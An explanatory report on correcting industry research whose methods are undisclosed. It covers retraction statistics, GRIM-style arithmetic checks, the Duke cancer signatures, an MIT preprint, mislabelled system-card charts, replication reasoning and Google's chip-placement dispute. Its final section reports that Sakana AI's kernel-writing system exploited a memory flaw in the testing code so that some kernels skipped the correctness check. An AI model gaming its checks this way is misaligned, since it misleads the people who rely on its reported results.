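# Correcting and retracting industry research when the methods are undisclosed

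## Kinds of correction and kinds of hidden method

Correcting published research means changing, flagging or disowning a finding. Editors and authors do this by attaching notices to the report. Other researchers supply the grounds for correction by repeating the study, reanalysing its data or inspecting evidence the public never sees. Almost all of this work depends on knowing how the authors reached their finding, but companies often withhold part of the method to protect a product, honour a contract or keep dangerous details from spreading.

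How much the secrecy matters depends on the finding. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts that an internal AI model had produced, and a day later it withdrew three of them over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A proof contains everything a reader needs to check it, so readers could find the mistake even though the model was secret. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) quotes an OpenAI claim from a month earlier that an internal model was "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", another OpenAI model. The proofs such a model writes are some evidence for that claim, but it can stand for months because nobody outside the company can test it by running the two models side by side.

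### Notices and checks

A **correction** is a published notice that changes part of a report whose main findings still stand. Journals also call it an erratum or corrigendum. By issuing one, the publisher accepts a particular error but does not imply that anyone has checked the rest of the report.

An **expression of concern** warns readers that serious doubts about a report are credible but unresolved. An editor can issue one without knowing whether the finding is wrong, so it suits a study whose data have gone missing. Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* lists missing data among the grounds for issuing one.

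A **retraction** is a notice that readers should no longer rely on a report's findings, while the report itself stays visible and marked. It does not always mean that the report was fraudulent or that anyone has shown its results to be wrong, though people tend to read it that way. According to the count given in Bradford's *Rising Retraction Rates*, misconduct accounted for 60% of retractions as of April 2026, which leaves a large minority with other causes. Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, found that 348 of the 354 retractions by the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a computing society that publishes journals and conference proceedings, cited compromised peer review. That is a fault in how the papers were vetted, and some of the results may be sound.

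A **withdrawal** is the removal of a preprint or self-published report by its own authors, without an editor's decision. (Publishers also use the word for an author pulling a manuscript before publication, as Oppenlaender does.) A withdrawal shows that the authors no longer stand behind the work, but they choose what reason to give.

Notices announce a judgement, but the evidence for it has to come from elsewhere. **Replication** means repeating a study with new data to see whether the finding recurs. If it does, the finding is probably real, though the original authors may still have been careless or dishonest. A failed replication is harder to interpret because either the finding is wrong or the second team did something differently. A company that has not published its methods can always claim that the second team did something differently.

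**Reanalysis** means analysing the original data again, by the original plan or a better one. It can show that a conclusion does not follow from the data the company recorded. It usually reveals much less about whether the company measured the right thing or handed over all the data.

In an **audit**, an outside party checks a company's claims against non-public evidence. The auditor can establish that a claim matches the company's own records. Readers cannot repeat the check, so they have to trust the auditor and trust that the company provided the right records.

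### How many retractions there are

Retractions are the best-counted type of notice because Retraction Watch, a news site, began tracking them in 2010 and later built a database. Crossref, a non-profit that maintains records of scholarly publications, acquired the database in 2023 and opened it to the public. Retraction Watch (2025) reported that it had passed 60,000 entries by August 2025. A year later, the site put the total at more than 66,000, with nearly 500 retractions a month.

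Some of those entries are notices other than retractions. In Oppenlaender's sample of ten publishers, 93.5% of 49,268 entries were retractions, 4.7% expressions of concern and 1.6% corrections, with a few reinstatements. If retractions made up the same share of the whole database, they would number about 62,000. According to *Retraction and correction of scientific articles due to conflicts of interest*, the database covers retractions systematically but includes other notices only when staff or readers identify them. The small share of corrections therefore does not mean that corrections are rare.

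The yearly totals for 2022, 2024 and 2025 come from *The Universal Law of Academic Capital* (2026), which reproduces them from the database and marks the last two as partial. The 2023 figure comes from a co-founder of Retraction Watch, who told Canada's parliament (openparliament.ca) that there were "well over 10,000" retractions, 88% more than in 2022. The figures are consistent, since an 88% increase on the 2022 total of 5,558 gives about 10,450. *Mapping Academic Integrity* (Zhou, Lou and colleagues, 2025) reports higher figures from Amend, a different database that collects notices from journals' own websites.

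| Year | Retraction Watch database | Amend database |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5,558 | not given |
| 2023 | well over 10,000 | over 14,000 |
| 2024 | 6,013 (partial) | over 10,000 |
| 2025 | 5,067 (partial) | over 9,000 |

Retractions peaked in 2023 mainly because the publisher Wiley retracted 11,000 papers after it bought Hindawi, another publisher, as Retraction Watch (2026) explained in testimony to a US congressional subcommittee. Retraction Watch also testified that staff were still entering the 2025 retractions by hand, which probably accounts for some of the gap between the databases in that year. The 2024 gap is harder to explain, and it is wide enough to warrant some caution about any single yearly total.

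Zhou and colleagues counted about 49,000 retracted articles among nearly 42 million published between 2000 and 2024, or roughly one in 850. The rate was 3.5 per 10,000 in physics and 34 per 10,000 in electrical engineering and computer science. Oppenlaender found 4 retractions per 10,000 publications at Elsevier and 320 at Hindawi. Much of that difference reflects how hard people looked for problems and whether the publisher then acted, so retraction rates don't show how common errors are.

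### Five things a company may withhold

A company may withhold its **raw data**, publishing averages and percentages but not the records of individual patients, animals or test runs. Outsiders can still check whether the published numbers are consistent with each other, but they can't reanalyze the data to see whether those numbers summarize the results properly.

Withholding the **procedure or code** blocks replication because a second team does not know which steps to repeat. In AI research the missing details are often mundane, such as the wording of prompts, the number of attempts or the amount of human help. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* describes how a model still in training attempted a set of research problems in mathematics. The company acknowledged that staff had sometimes suggested strategies for the model to retry. The staff's share of the credit depends on how often they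 did so and what they typed.

The number of failures matters just as much. When OpenAI published solutions to ten long-standing problems in the summer of 2026, at a stated cost of under $2,000 each, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the company had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent money on without success. He did not dispute the proofs, but argued that ten successes in ten attempts and ten in a thousand would indicate very different models. OpenAI did supply this figure for its October release. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, or about one for every eleven problems.

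A company may withhold the **object studied**, meaning the compound, device or model itself. Outsiders then cannot carry out the procedure, even if the company describes it fully. Anyone who can buy access to an AI model can run a **black-box test**, which uses only the system's inputs and outputs. Outsiders cannot test an internal model even this way. If the company sells access but updates the model, outsiders end up testing something slightly different from what the report described.

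**The identity of the source.** A report may rely on unnamed hospitals, informants, contractors or testers. This prevents tracing, which means going back to the source to check whether it exists and supplied what the report attributes to it.

 

Errors in the World Bank's March 2025 report on obesity in South Asia were traceable because the report named its sources. Muhammad Azam, a researcher in Lahore, looked up the references and found several that seemed wrong. Retraction Watch then questioned the bank, which took the report down for review. At least 14 of the references did not exist, according to Retraction Watch's *Cheers to 2025*.

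Outsiders have a much harder time establishing where a result came from when the only records are the company's own. After OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, a dispute arose over whether unpublished work by two outside mathematicians had influenced it. Scientific American quoted Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, denying this: "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models." OpenAI holds the logs of what staff typed, which would bear on the question.

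**Redacted passages.** Redaction is the removal of confidential passages from a report before the public sees it. It prevents readers from checking whether the conclusion follows from the argument. A missing passage might hold a minor detail or the main evidence, and often only an auditor with the full text can tell which.

### Who does the correcting

Every correction takes four steps. Someone notices a problem, someone tests whether it is real, someone decides what to do about it, and someone tells the readers.

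For a journal paper, different people usually take these steps. Readers notice problems, and many post their doubts on PubPeer, a website for comments on published papers. Other researchers, the authors' university or the journal's staff do the testing. The editor decides, generally using the criteria of the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a membership body for publishers and editors, and the publisher issues the notice. In December 2025, for example, The BMJ retracted a trial of treatments for cardiac arrest after an expert questioned how the investigators had randomised the patients.

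This arrangement is slow and misses a lot. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*, an editor-in-chief's essay, cites a study of more than 17,000 publications that PubPeer users had flagged and reports that 21.5% of them ended in a correction. Oppenlaender found that the median retraction at the publisher PLoS came more than four years after publication. Still, the editor neither did the original research nor employs the people who did, and can publish a notice against their wishes. COPE's current guidance even tells editors not to delay a retraction because authors are uncooperative, as Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* reported.

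Conference papers, which carry much of the research in computing, have a weaker version of this. The committee that chose the papers has usually moved on by the time a problem surfaces, so the decision falls to the society that published the proceedings, and practice varies widely. The engineering society IEEE retracts quickly, with a median delay of 41 days, but Oppenlaender found that 9,526 of its 10,094 retractions came with little or no information about the reason. ACM has signed up to COPE for 48 journals rather than everything it publishes, and it keeps removed works in a "dark archive" closed to the public.

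A preprint is a manuscript that authors post before peer review or instead of it. Anyone may notice a possible error in a preprint and test for it, and the authors then decide whether to revise or withdraw the manuscript. The server's operators may screen submissions, but they do not decide whether the findings are correct.

A company that publishes a report on its own website, without a journal editor, does nearly all of this itself. Outsiders may notice something odd, but the company holds the evidence needed to check it, decides whether the error matters, and controls the page where a notice would appear. The World Bank was in much the same position with its obesity report, since it employed three of the four authors and also ran the repository. Less formal claims can be deleted without any notice. In October 2025, after critics objected, an OpenAI manager deleted a post that credited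 GPT-5 with solving ten open mathematical problems, The Decoder reported.

### System cards and risk reports

AI companies publish two main kinds of report about the safety of their own models. One is the system card, which accompanies a model and reports its capability and safety tests. It might give the model's score on a set of programming tasks, the share of harmful requests it refused, and the results of attempts to make it help with a cyberattack. A system card can run to hundreds of pages.

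A risk report is a company's periodic written argument, with test results among its premises, about how much risk its models and practices pose. The company might argue that a model cannot yet carry out some dangerous task, that the company's monitoring would probably catch an attempt, and that the remaining risk is therefore low. Errors in a system card are often wrong numbers or badly run tests, but a risk report can also be wrong when every number is right, because of a faulty inference or a mistaken assumption about how well the monitoring works.

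Either document can involve all five kinds of withholding, sometimes for good reasons. A company may keep test questions private so that later models do not train on them, and it may leave out details that would help someone build a weapon. It may also have tested an earlier version of the model it released. An outsider who suspects a mistake therefore starts with the published text and whatever access to the model the company sells.

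## Finding errors from the published report alone

The published text is sometimes enough to prove that a number is wrong. For a given sample size, averages of whole numbers can take only certain values, so a reader can spot an impossible average without seeing the underlying data.

### Impossible averages

*The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) describes a way to check whether a reported mean of whole-number data is possible for the given sample size (GRIM stands for granularity-related inconsistency of means). In its invented example, 28 people rate the strength of a belief from 1 to 7, and the reported mean is 5.19. The ratings are whole numbers, so their total must be too. Multiplying 5.19 by 28 gives 145.32, so the nearest possible totals are 145 and 146. But 145/28 rounds to 5.18 and 146/28 rounds to 5.21, so no set of ratings could produce a mean of 5.19.

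A failed check shows that somebody made a mistake, but not what the correct mean is or whether the mistake was a typing slip or a fabrication. The check also weakens as samples grow. With 28 people, only 28 of the 100 possible pairs of digits after the decimal point can occur, so a mean with random decimals would fail about 72% of the time. With 75 people it would fail 25% of the time, and with 100 or more almost never. If an article contains several wrong means, the check is more likely to catch at least one. Brown and Heathers calculated that six mistyped means from a sample of 75 would all pass only 17.8% of the time.

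Brown and Heathers tried the test on 260 recent articles from leading psychology journals. Only 71 reported numbers that the test could check, and 36 of those contained at least one mean that looked impossible. They asked for the data behind 21 articles and received nine data sets, all of which confirmed at least one reporting error. Two of the nine articles needed extensive corrections. Researchers who share their data may differ from those who don't, but the test takes only a minute and correctly flagged all nine articles that could be checked. *The GRIMMER test* (Anaya, 2016) extended the idea to measures of how widely the answers vary.

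False alarms happen, usually because the critic guessed wrong about how the researchers built a score. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes a dispute over experiments on whether men can smell women's sexual arousal. A critic found several impossible means by assuming that each man had given one rating. The researchers replied that each score combined two or three ratings, which allows finer fractions, and this made some of those means possible. A dropped zero can also matter, since with 16 people a mean of 3.4 is possible but 3.40 is not.

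### Benchmark scores

The same arithmetic works on AI benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. A model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. On a benchmark of 500 questions, a model that answers 353 correctly scores 70.6%, and one that answers 354 correctly scores 70.8%. A score of 70.7% would take 353.5 correct answers. If a company reports 70.7% for a single run, it either made an error or left something out, such as a rule for partial credit or a decision to drop some questions.

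Half of all scores with one decimal place are impossible on such a benchmark. An invented score therefore has an even chance of being a possible one, but the chance that ten would all be possible is only about one in a thousand.

This check doesn't work if the company averages more than one run. If the model takes a 500-question test twice, the total is out of 1,000, so 707 correct answers give exactly 70.7%, and every score with one decimal place is possible. jc-aiwiki's *Claude Mythos Preview*, a third-party summary of a report by the AI company Anthropic, lists a score of 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. No single run could produce that score, since it would mean solving 469.5 problems, but two runs with 469 and 470 solved would average exactly 93.9%. Companies often average several runs, so the figure is no reason for suspicion, but a reader who doesn't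 know the number of runs can't use the check.

A company could easily preserve this check by publishing the number of runs and the number of correct answers in each. Even reporting scores to one more decimal place would help, because some scores on a 500-question benchmark would then be impossible if the company averaged fewer than 20 runs.

The check does not work on large benchmarks, because a percentage with one decimal place can be checked only if the benchmark has no more than 1,000 questions. In February 2026, Anthropic changed the score of its model Claude Opus 4.6 on MMMU-Pro, a test of reasoning about images, from 70.7% to 70.6% (Anthropic, 2026). MMMU-Pro has well over 1,000 questions, so both scores are possible and no reader could have found the error by calculation.

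### The Duke cancer signatures

When a report comes with data files but too little explanation of what the researchers did to them, a patient outsider can try to work backwards from the results to the method.

In late 2006 Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke University announced a way to predict which chemotherapy drugs would work for a patient. They took cancer cell lines grown in laboratories, picked out those most sensitive and most resistant to a drug, and looked for the genes whose activity differed most between the two groups. The resulting pattern, or signature, was supposed to show which patients the drug would help. Doctors at the MD Anderson cancer centre in Texas wanted to use the method, and two statisticians there, Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, examined it for them.

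An early clue came from the patient counts. The Duke paper reported a test on samples from 122 leukaemia patients, of whom 23 were sensitive to the drug doxorubicin and 99 were resistant. The public data set it cited contained 94 patients sensitive to a closely related drug and 28 resistant to it. Baggerly and Coombes (2009) pointed out in *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines* that the totals agree but the proportions are nearly reversed. If the Duke team had swapped the labels, a signature that accurately predicted them would steer doxorubicin towards the patients least likely to benefit. Potti and Nevins had replied in 2007 that the labels were correct and the approach "reproducible and robust".

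The Duke team also posted a data file with 144 unnamed columns and 8,958 unlabeled rows. Baggerly and Coombes knew that 22 of the columns should describe cell lines from a standard public collection, but the numbers did not match the public ones. By experimenting, they worked out that the Duke team had taken logarithms, rescaled each row, reversed the logarithms and rounded to two decimal places. When they did the same to the public data and compared every row of one table with every row of the other, all 8,958 rows matched exactly.

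Identifying the cell line in each column revealed that the "sensitive" and "resistant" labels were reversed. One of the lines labelled "sensitive" was NCI/ADR-RES, whose name is short for "adriamycin resistant", and adriamycin is another name for doxorubicin.

The patients' data also contained repeats, with only 84 distinct samples among the 122. One sample appeared four times, labelled sensitive once and resistant three times. Across their five case studies, Baggerly and Coombes found that the most common errors were simple, such as a list slipping by a row or a column. A one-row slip attaches each gene's name to its neighbour's measurements, and nobody is likely to notice it by eye in a table with thousands of rows.

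The process took years. Baggerly and Coombes first published their objections in 2007, and their full account appeared nearly three years after the original paper. Meanwhile, the journal had issued two corrections. The second acknowledged repeated samples, but both left the main finding in place. Doctors were already using the signatures to assign patients to treatments in clinical trials, including a lung cancer trial that chose between cisplatin and pemetrexed. Duke closed its trials in 2010, and *Nature Medicine* retracted the original paper in January 2011. In 2015 the US Office of Research Integrity found that Potti had committed misconduct by including false data. Readers could detect the reversed labels from the posted files but could not tell why they were reversed.

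The reconstruction also depended on the cell-line data, which happened to be public, so Baggerly and Coombes could match the unidentified columns against them. A company that tests its own compound or its own model usually keeps both the inputs and the outputs private. Even publishing raw data is often not enough. Baggerly and Coombes cite a survey of 18 papers in *Nature Genetics*, which required authors to deposit their data. The survey found that 10 of the papers were impossible to reproduce even in principle.

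### A study of an unnamed company

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted a preprint about an AI tool for discovering new materials. It described an experiment on 1,018 scientists at a large, unnamed American company and reported that scientists who had the tool discovered 44% more materials. The result attracted much attention because good evidence on whether AI speeds up science was scarce.

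The doubts about the preprint came from people who knew how such a laboratory works. No one has publicly shown that it reports an impossible mean. In January 2025, a computer scientist with experience in materials science took concerns to Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists thanked in the preprint, according to TechCrunch's *MIT disavows doctoral student paper on AI’s productivity benefits*. Other readers later pointed to the preprint's data on how the scientists divided their working time. These data covered every month, supposedly came from automatic analysis of the scientists' written records, and barely changed in the year before the AI tool arrived. Real data of that kind are rarely so complete or smooth, which is a reason to ask for the data but does not prove that they are false.

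Acemoglu and Autor passed the concerns to MIT, which began a confidential review in early February. MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), published on 16 May, announced that the university had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". MIT understood that only authors could request withdrawals from arXiv, the server that hosted the preprint, so it had told Toner-Rodgers to make the request. When he did not, MIT itself asked arXiv to mark the preprint as withdrawn. It also contacted *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, where he had submitted the work.

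If the preprint had named the company, a sceptic could have asked it in November whether the experiment had taken place. Because the company was anonymous, almost no one could ask, and the doubts stayed private until MIT, which had power over the author, had finished its own inquiry. MIT's process had its own pace, so it is unclear how much of the six-month delay was due to anonymity, but a phone call to the company would probably have settled the question much sooner. Researchers had met the same obstacle in 2020, when the data company Surgisphere would not identify the hospitals behind its Covid-19 studies.

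Companies have ordinary reasons to ask researchers for anonymity, so an unnamed source is weak evidence of fraud. Student privacy law prevents MIT from disclosing what its review found, so readers of its statement have to take the university's word that the data are unreliable.

### Two charts in a system card

System cards give readers more to compare because many results appear in both a chart and the text. In April 2026, Anthropic published a card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected partners. Most outsiders could not test the model, so they had to rely almost entirely on the card.

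A reader noticed that two charts in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) seemed to be labelled as the opposite of what they showed. One showed how models respond to questions built on a false assumption, such as a question about a theory that doesn't exist. Its caption called the measure a "dishonesty rate", and Mythos Preview had the highest bar, at 80.0%, yet the text described the same model as the most likely to push back on false premises. The other chart covered cases where a model pretends to have a tool or a document that nobody gave it. Its caption read "hallucination rate", and Mythos Preview again had the highest bars, while the text gave it the lowest rate.

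The text was almost certainly right. According to the text, Claude Opus 4.6's hallucination rate on this test is inflated because Anthropic chose prompts that tended to trip that model up. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the card, gives the bars for the missing-tool case as 26.0% for Opus 4.6 and 84.8% for Mythos Preview. If those were hallucination rates, Opus 4.6 would look much better than Mythos Preview despite the choice of prompts. The chart is consistent with everything in the text if the figures are percentages of honest answers.

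The reader also gave the card to Claude Opus 4.6 and asked whether any of the plots had problems. It flagged the "dishonesty" chart first. Anthropic could have run a check like this before publication with very little effort.

The mistake was harmless to anyone who read the paragraph beside the chart, but many people look only at the chart. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, news outlets gave conflicting accounts of the same kind of result. The Decoder reported that the new model had the lowest hallucination rate of the models tested when a tool was missing. Another outlet interpreted scores of around 90% as hallucination rates, which would mean the model nearly always made something up.

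It is unclear whether Anthropic ever fixed the captions. The version of the card dated 8 April lists several corrections, including the removal of a quotation from a different model, but both captions are unchanged, though that version may predate the reader's complaint. jc-aiwiki mentions further corrections on 14 April without describing them. Anthropic does record such corrections at least sometimes. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it noted that it had replaced a wrong model name on several figures.

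### False reports that pass

Every check so far looks for a conflict, either between two parts of a report or between the report and something public, so these checks miss a false report that contains no such conflict. For example, someone who invents 28 ratings and then averages them will always produce a possible mean. The chart labels stood out only because whoever wrote the text knew which model had done best. If that person had relied on the mislabelled charts, the text would have repeated the error and the card would have been consistent.

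Passing the check is weak evidence that a number is genuine. On a 500-question benchmark with a single run, an honestly reported score always passes and an invented one passes half the time, so a pass only doubles the odds that the score is genuine. If the company may have averaged two runs, a pass is no evidence.

An honest report can pass an arithmetic check and still mislead. For example, some of the benchmark's questions could have leaked into the model's training data, or a bug in the scoring program could have marked wrong answers as right. The company would still calculate correctly and publish an arithmetically possible percentage, so checking the arithmetic would not reveal that the model was worse than its score. To find that out, someone with access to the model would have to run fresh questions or a second scoring program.

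## Replicating a study whose recipe is missing

A sceptic who has checked everything the published text allows can try to replicate the study. But a failed replication is weaker evidence against the original result if the company has withheld part of the method.

Some invented numbers show how much less. Suppose a reader gives a finding a 50% chance of being true, and replications of false findings fail 95% of the time. If the finding is true and the authors have fully described their methods, a competent team might still fail 20% of the time through bad luck. Out of 200 such findings, 100 are true and 100 are false. Replications fail for 20 of the true ones and 95 of the false ones, so after a failure the chance that the finding is true is 20 in 115, or about 17%.

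Now suppose part of the recipe is missing, so the second team has to guess at some steps and fails 60% of the time even when the finding is true. Of the 155 failed replications, 60 now involve true findings, so the reader's belief that the finding is true falls only to about 39%.

| | Chance of failure if the finding is true | Belief after a failure | Belief after a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method published | 20% | 17% | 94% |
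| Part of the method missing | 60% | 39% | 89% |

The last column shows that a successful replication is almost as convincing when the recipe is missing as when it is published. Keeping the recipe secret therefore mainly weakens the evidence that failed replications provide against a finding.

Several failed replications can make up for the missing recipe, but only if they are independent. On these numbers, three independent failures would lower the reader's confidence to 20%, and a fourth would lower it to 14%. In practice, every outside team lacks the same step, so the tenth failure may have the same cause as the first. Reducing the guesswork helps more, either by asking the original authors or by first reproducing one of their published results to show that the new set-up works.

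### Cancer biology

The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology measured how often papers omit details needed to repeat their experiments, in a field where most authors have no product to protect. The team planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 high-impact papers. For each paper, it wrote a protocol and a data analysis plan, and reviewers had to accept both before lab work began. The original authors took part in the review where possible, so they could object to a wrong step before anyone knew the result.

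Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021) reported in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* that none of the 193 experiments they planned to replicate came with enough detail to design a protocol without asking the original authors. Those authors were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments, and were no help or did not reply for 32%. The data needed to calculate the original effect size were public for only four experiments, and the team could not get them for 68% even by asking. Two-thirds of the accepted protocols needed changes once work began, and the team could make only 41% of those changes. They completed 50 experiments from 23 papers.

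Those 50 experiments tested 158 effects, of which 136 were positive, meaning the original paper had reported a difference. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) reports that, for positive effects, the median in the replications was 85% smaller than the median in the originals. The team also applied five yes-or-no criteria to the effects that had numerical values, and 39 of 97 positive effects passed at least three.

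Some of this shrinkage would occur even if every finding were true, because journals favour striking results, which tend to be overestimates. Missing steps may account for some more. But the team could finish an experiment only if it had worked out a usable protocol, so the 50 it finished were probably better documented than the 143 it gave up on. Missing steps therefore probably don't explain most of the 85% drop.

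Scientists had earlier reported that two drug companies often could not confirm published findings. In 2011 the Bayer scientists Prinz, Schlange and Asadullah described 67 in-house projects, most of them on cancer, that had started from published findings. The company's results fully agreed with the literature in only 20–25% of the projects. In 2012 Glenn Begley, formerly head of cancer research at Amgen, and Lee Ellis of MD Anderson reported that Amgen's scientists had tried to confirm 53 "landmark" papers and succeeded with six.

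Amgen's claim became a standard citation for the unreliability of cancer research, but outsiders could not check it. Begley and Ellis did not name most of the papers or publish Amgen's methods or data. Some of the original authors had made Amgen sign confidentiality agreements before they would help. Readers had to take the company's word for what counted as a confirmation and how closely its scientists had followed the original methods. Begley and Ellis did say that when a replication failed, Amgen contacted the original authors, exchanged materials with them and sometimes repeated the work in their laboratories, which is more than most replicators do.

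In 2016 Amgen published full accounts of three failed replications of research on diabetes and brain diseases, but it said it had no plans to release details of the 53 studies. The cancer biology project deserves much more weight than either company's figure, because it published its protocols and data along with the results.

### Google's chip-placement paper

The longest-running dispute in AI over undisclosed methods concerns chip design. One step in designing a chip is deciding where to put the macros, which are large components such as blocks of memory. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, a 2021 Google paper in *Nature*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues claimed that their software could produce layouts in under six hours that matched or beat those of human experts. The software learns by trial and error. It places the macros one at a time, then receives a score based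 on the estimated length of the wiring and how crowded the layout is. Before starting on a new design, it practises on older ones, a step Google calls pre-training.

The main results concerned five blocks of Google's own AI chips. Google has never released those designs, and the paper did not give the number or sizes of the macros in them, an omission Markov (2024) criticized in *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*. Google published code seven months after the paper, but two components came only as compiled programs that outsiders could run but not read. The code for simulated annealing, one of the rival methods in the comparison, was missing. Annealing, which dates from the 1980s, starts with any layout and makes many small changes, one after another, mostly keeping the ones that help. The paper also left out a step in which Google's program used a rough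 initial layout from commercial software. Google's authors say this step made no difference.

The first critics worked at Google. They tested the software on 17 public circuits and reported that annealing did better. Google refused to let them publish, and an internal committee concluded that their experiments did not support their claims. A researcher whom Google fired in 2022 later sued and alleged that the *Nature* paper was fraudulent. The paper's authors deny this and cite a court declaration that he had told an investigator he had no evidence of fraud.

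A group at the University of California, San Diego, led by Chung-Kuan Cheng and Andrew Kahng, then spent about a year rebuilding the missing parts, with help from Google engineers. In early 2023 they reported that human experts usually beat Google's software. Kahng had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and written an accompanying commentary. In September 2023 the journal added an editor's note to the paper that its performance claims were in question, and a day later it retracted the commentary because Kahng had changed his mind, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary*.

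*That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) replied that the San Diego group had not run Google's method. It said the group had skipped pre-training, stopped training too early, and used test designs with older chip technology. The group had also used 26 processes to gather experience where Google used 512, and 8 graphics processors where Google used 16. The paper reported that, on one public design, the software without pre-training needed 48 hours to approach what the pre-trained version reached in six.

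Differences like these make a failed replication hard to interpret, and the one about pre-training was serious. But Google had not released its pre-trained model or the designs used to train it, and it stated in its instructions that training from scratch gave results as good as the paper's or better. Goldie and colleagues answer that anyone could have pre-trained the software by running it on several examples. The code did allow this, but a replicator using different examples would have produced a different model, and Google could have objected to that too.

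*Nature* closed its investigation in 2024. According to Goldie and colleagues, an editor told the authors that there was "little that actually needs correcting". That September, the journal removed its note and published an addendum by the authors. Google also released a pre-trained model and named the method AlphaChip. *Updates Spark Uproar*, in Communications of the ACM, reported that the magazine had asked Google for AlphaChip's benchmark results but had not received them.

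The release let the San Diego group answer most of the objections. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) heavily revised their study as *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a journal accepted in December 2025. They started from Google's pre-trained model, raised the number of processes to 256, doubled the length of training and added designs in modern chip technology. They still used 8 graphics processors, citing a later Google paper that recommended that set-up.

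They also tried the method on the one modern design that Google had made public. Their AlphaChip run scored 0.761, where lower is better, and Google's published run works out to 0.787. Their result was at least as good as Google's, which removes most of the concern that they ran the software badly. Annealing scored 0.750 on the same design. It took 11 hours on a single server without graphics processors, while AlphaChip took 55 hours on far more hardware.

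Across nine other tests, annealing produced shorter wiring than AlphaChip in seven and a better score in six, though AlphaChip did better on one measure of timing in most of them. Human experts beat AlphaChip in five of the six tests on large designs. Pre-training mattered for one design with 532 macros, where the pre-trained model worked and training from scratch never did, but annealing still did better.

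The 2023 failure was close to the 60% case in the earlier example, and the later failure is much closer to the 20% case. The broad claim that the method beats the best existing ones now looks wrong. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no successful reproduction published by anyone outside Google.

The narrower claim that the software beat Google's engineers and tools on Google's own chips has not been refuted. Goldie and colleagues report that three successive generations of those chips used 10, 15 and 25 AlphaChip layouts. In a blind 2020 comparison on 20 blocks, they say, AlphaChip beat one commercial program 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with the rest tied. The software vendors' licences forbid Google to publish the details of the comparison. Markov suggests that Google may simply have been using its own product on blocks where quality mattered little. Google calls this absurd,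 given what the chips are worth to it. Nobody outside the company can settle this without the designs.

Most of the people in this dispute have something at stake. Kahng helped write one of the programs that Google claimed to have outperformed. Markov works for Synopsys, which sells chip-design software. According to Goldie and colleagues, he also co-wrote the internal Google critique that his article cites as independent evidence. Goldie and her co-authors are defending their own paper. The San Diego results carry the most weight because the group published its scripts and data, and other researchers have independently reproduced its annealing results.

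### Testing an AI model from outside

An AI model that is on sale is much easier to test because nobody has to rebuild it. A black-box test is a good guide to what customers are getting, but it is a weaker check on a score the company announced earlier.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, the research organisation that built FrontierMath, tested o3 when it went on sale the following April and got about 10% (Dataconomy, 2025), a difference too large to be due to chance.

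The scores may differ because the two tests used different questions. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, Epoch noted that OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If the larger set includes the smaller one, a model that solved a quarter of the 180 problems, or 45, and none of the added ones would still score over 15%.

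The model had also changed. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 on a different benchmark before its release, said the public version "is a different model" and that every version on sale used less computing power than the one it had tested. An OpenAI employee said the company had tuned the released model for speed and everyday use. OpenAI's December results had included a lower figure that matched Epoch's.

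The 25% may therefore have been accurate for a model that nobody could buy, running with more computing power than any customer would get, or it may have contained a mistake. An outsider could find out which only by running the December model or reading the records of the December test. Epoch's result does show that the figure was a poor guide to the product's performance.

Epoch was not a fully independent tester. OpenAI had commissioned FrontierMath and owns it, and most people learned of the connection only on the day OpenAI announced o3, as The Decoder reported. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that, under the contract, Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the connection. Still, Epoch published a result that embarrassed its client, which is some evidence that the funding did not bias the test in OpenAI's favour.

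Outsiders resolved a case at Sakana AI, a Japanese start-up, much faster. In February 2025 the company announced an AI system that writes kernels, the small programs that do the calculations on a graphics processor. Sakana claimed these kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard ones, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). It also released the kernels, so readers could run them. One reader measured a threefold slowdown where Sakana had reported a large gain, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model*.

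Sakana's AI system had found a flaw in how the company's testing code handled memory, and the flaw let some kernels skip the check that their answers were correct. By 22 February, within days of the announcement, Sakana had admitted this, thanked the readers who found the problem, and promised to revise its paper. *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025) preserves the statement. If Sakana had published only the speeds, outsiders could have said the numbers looked too good, but Sakana could have replied that those outsiders had not seen the kernels.

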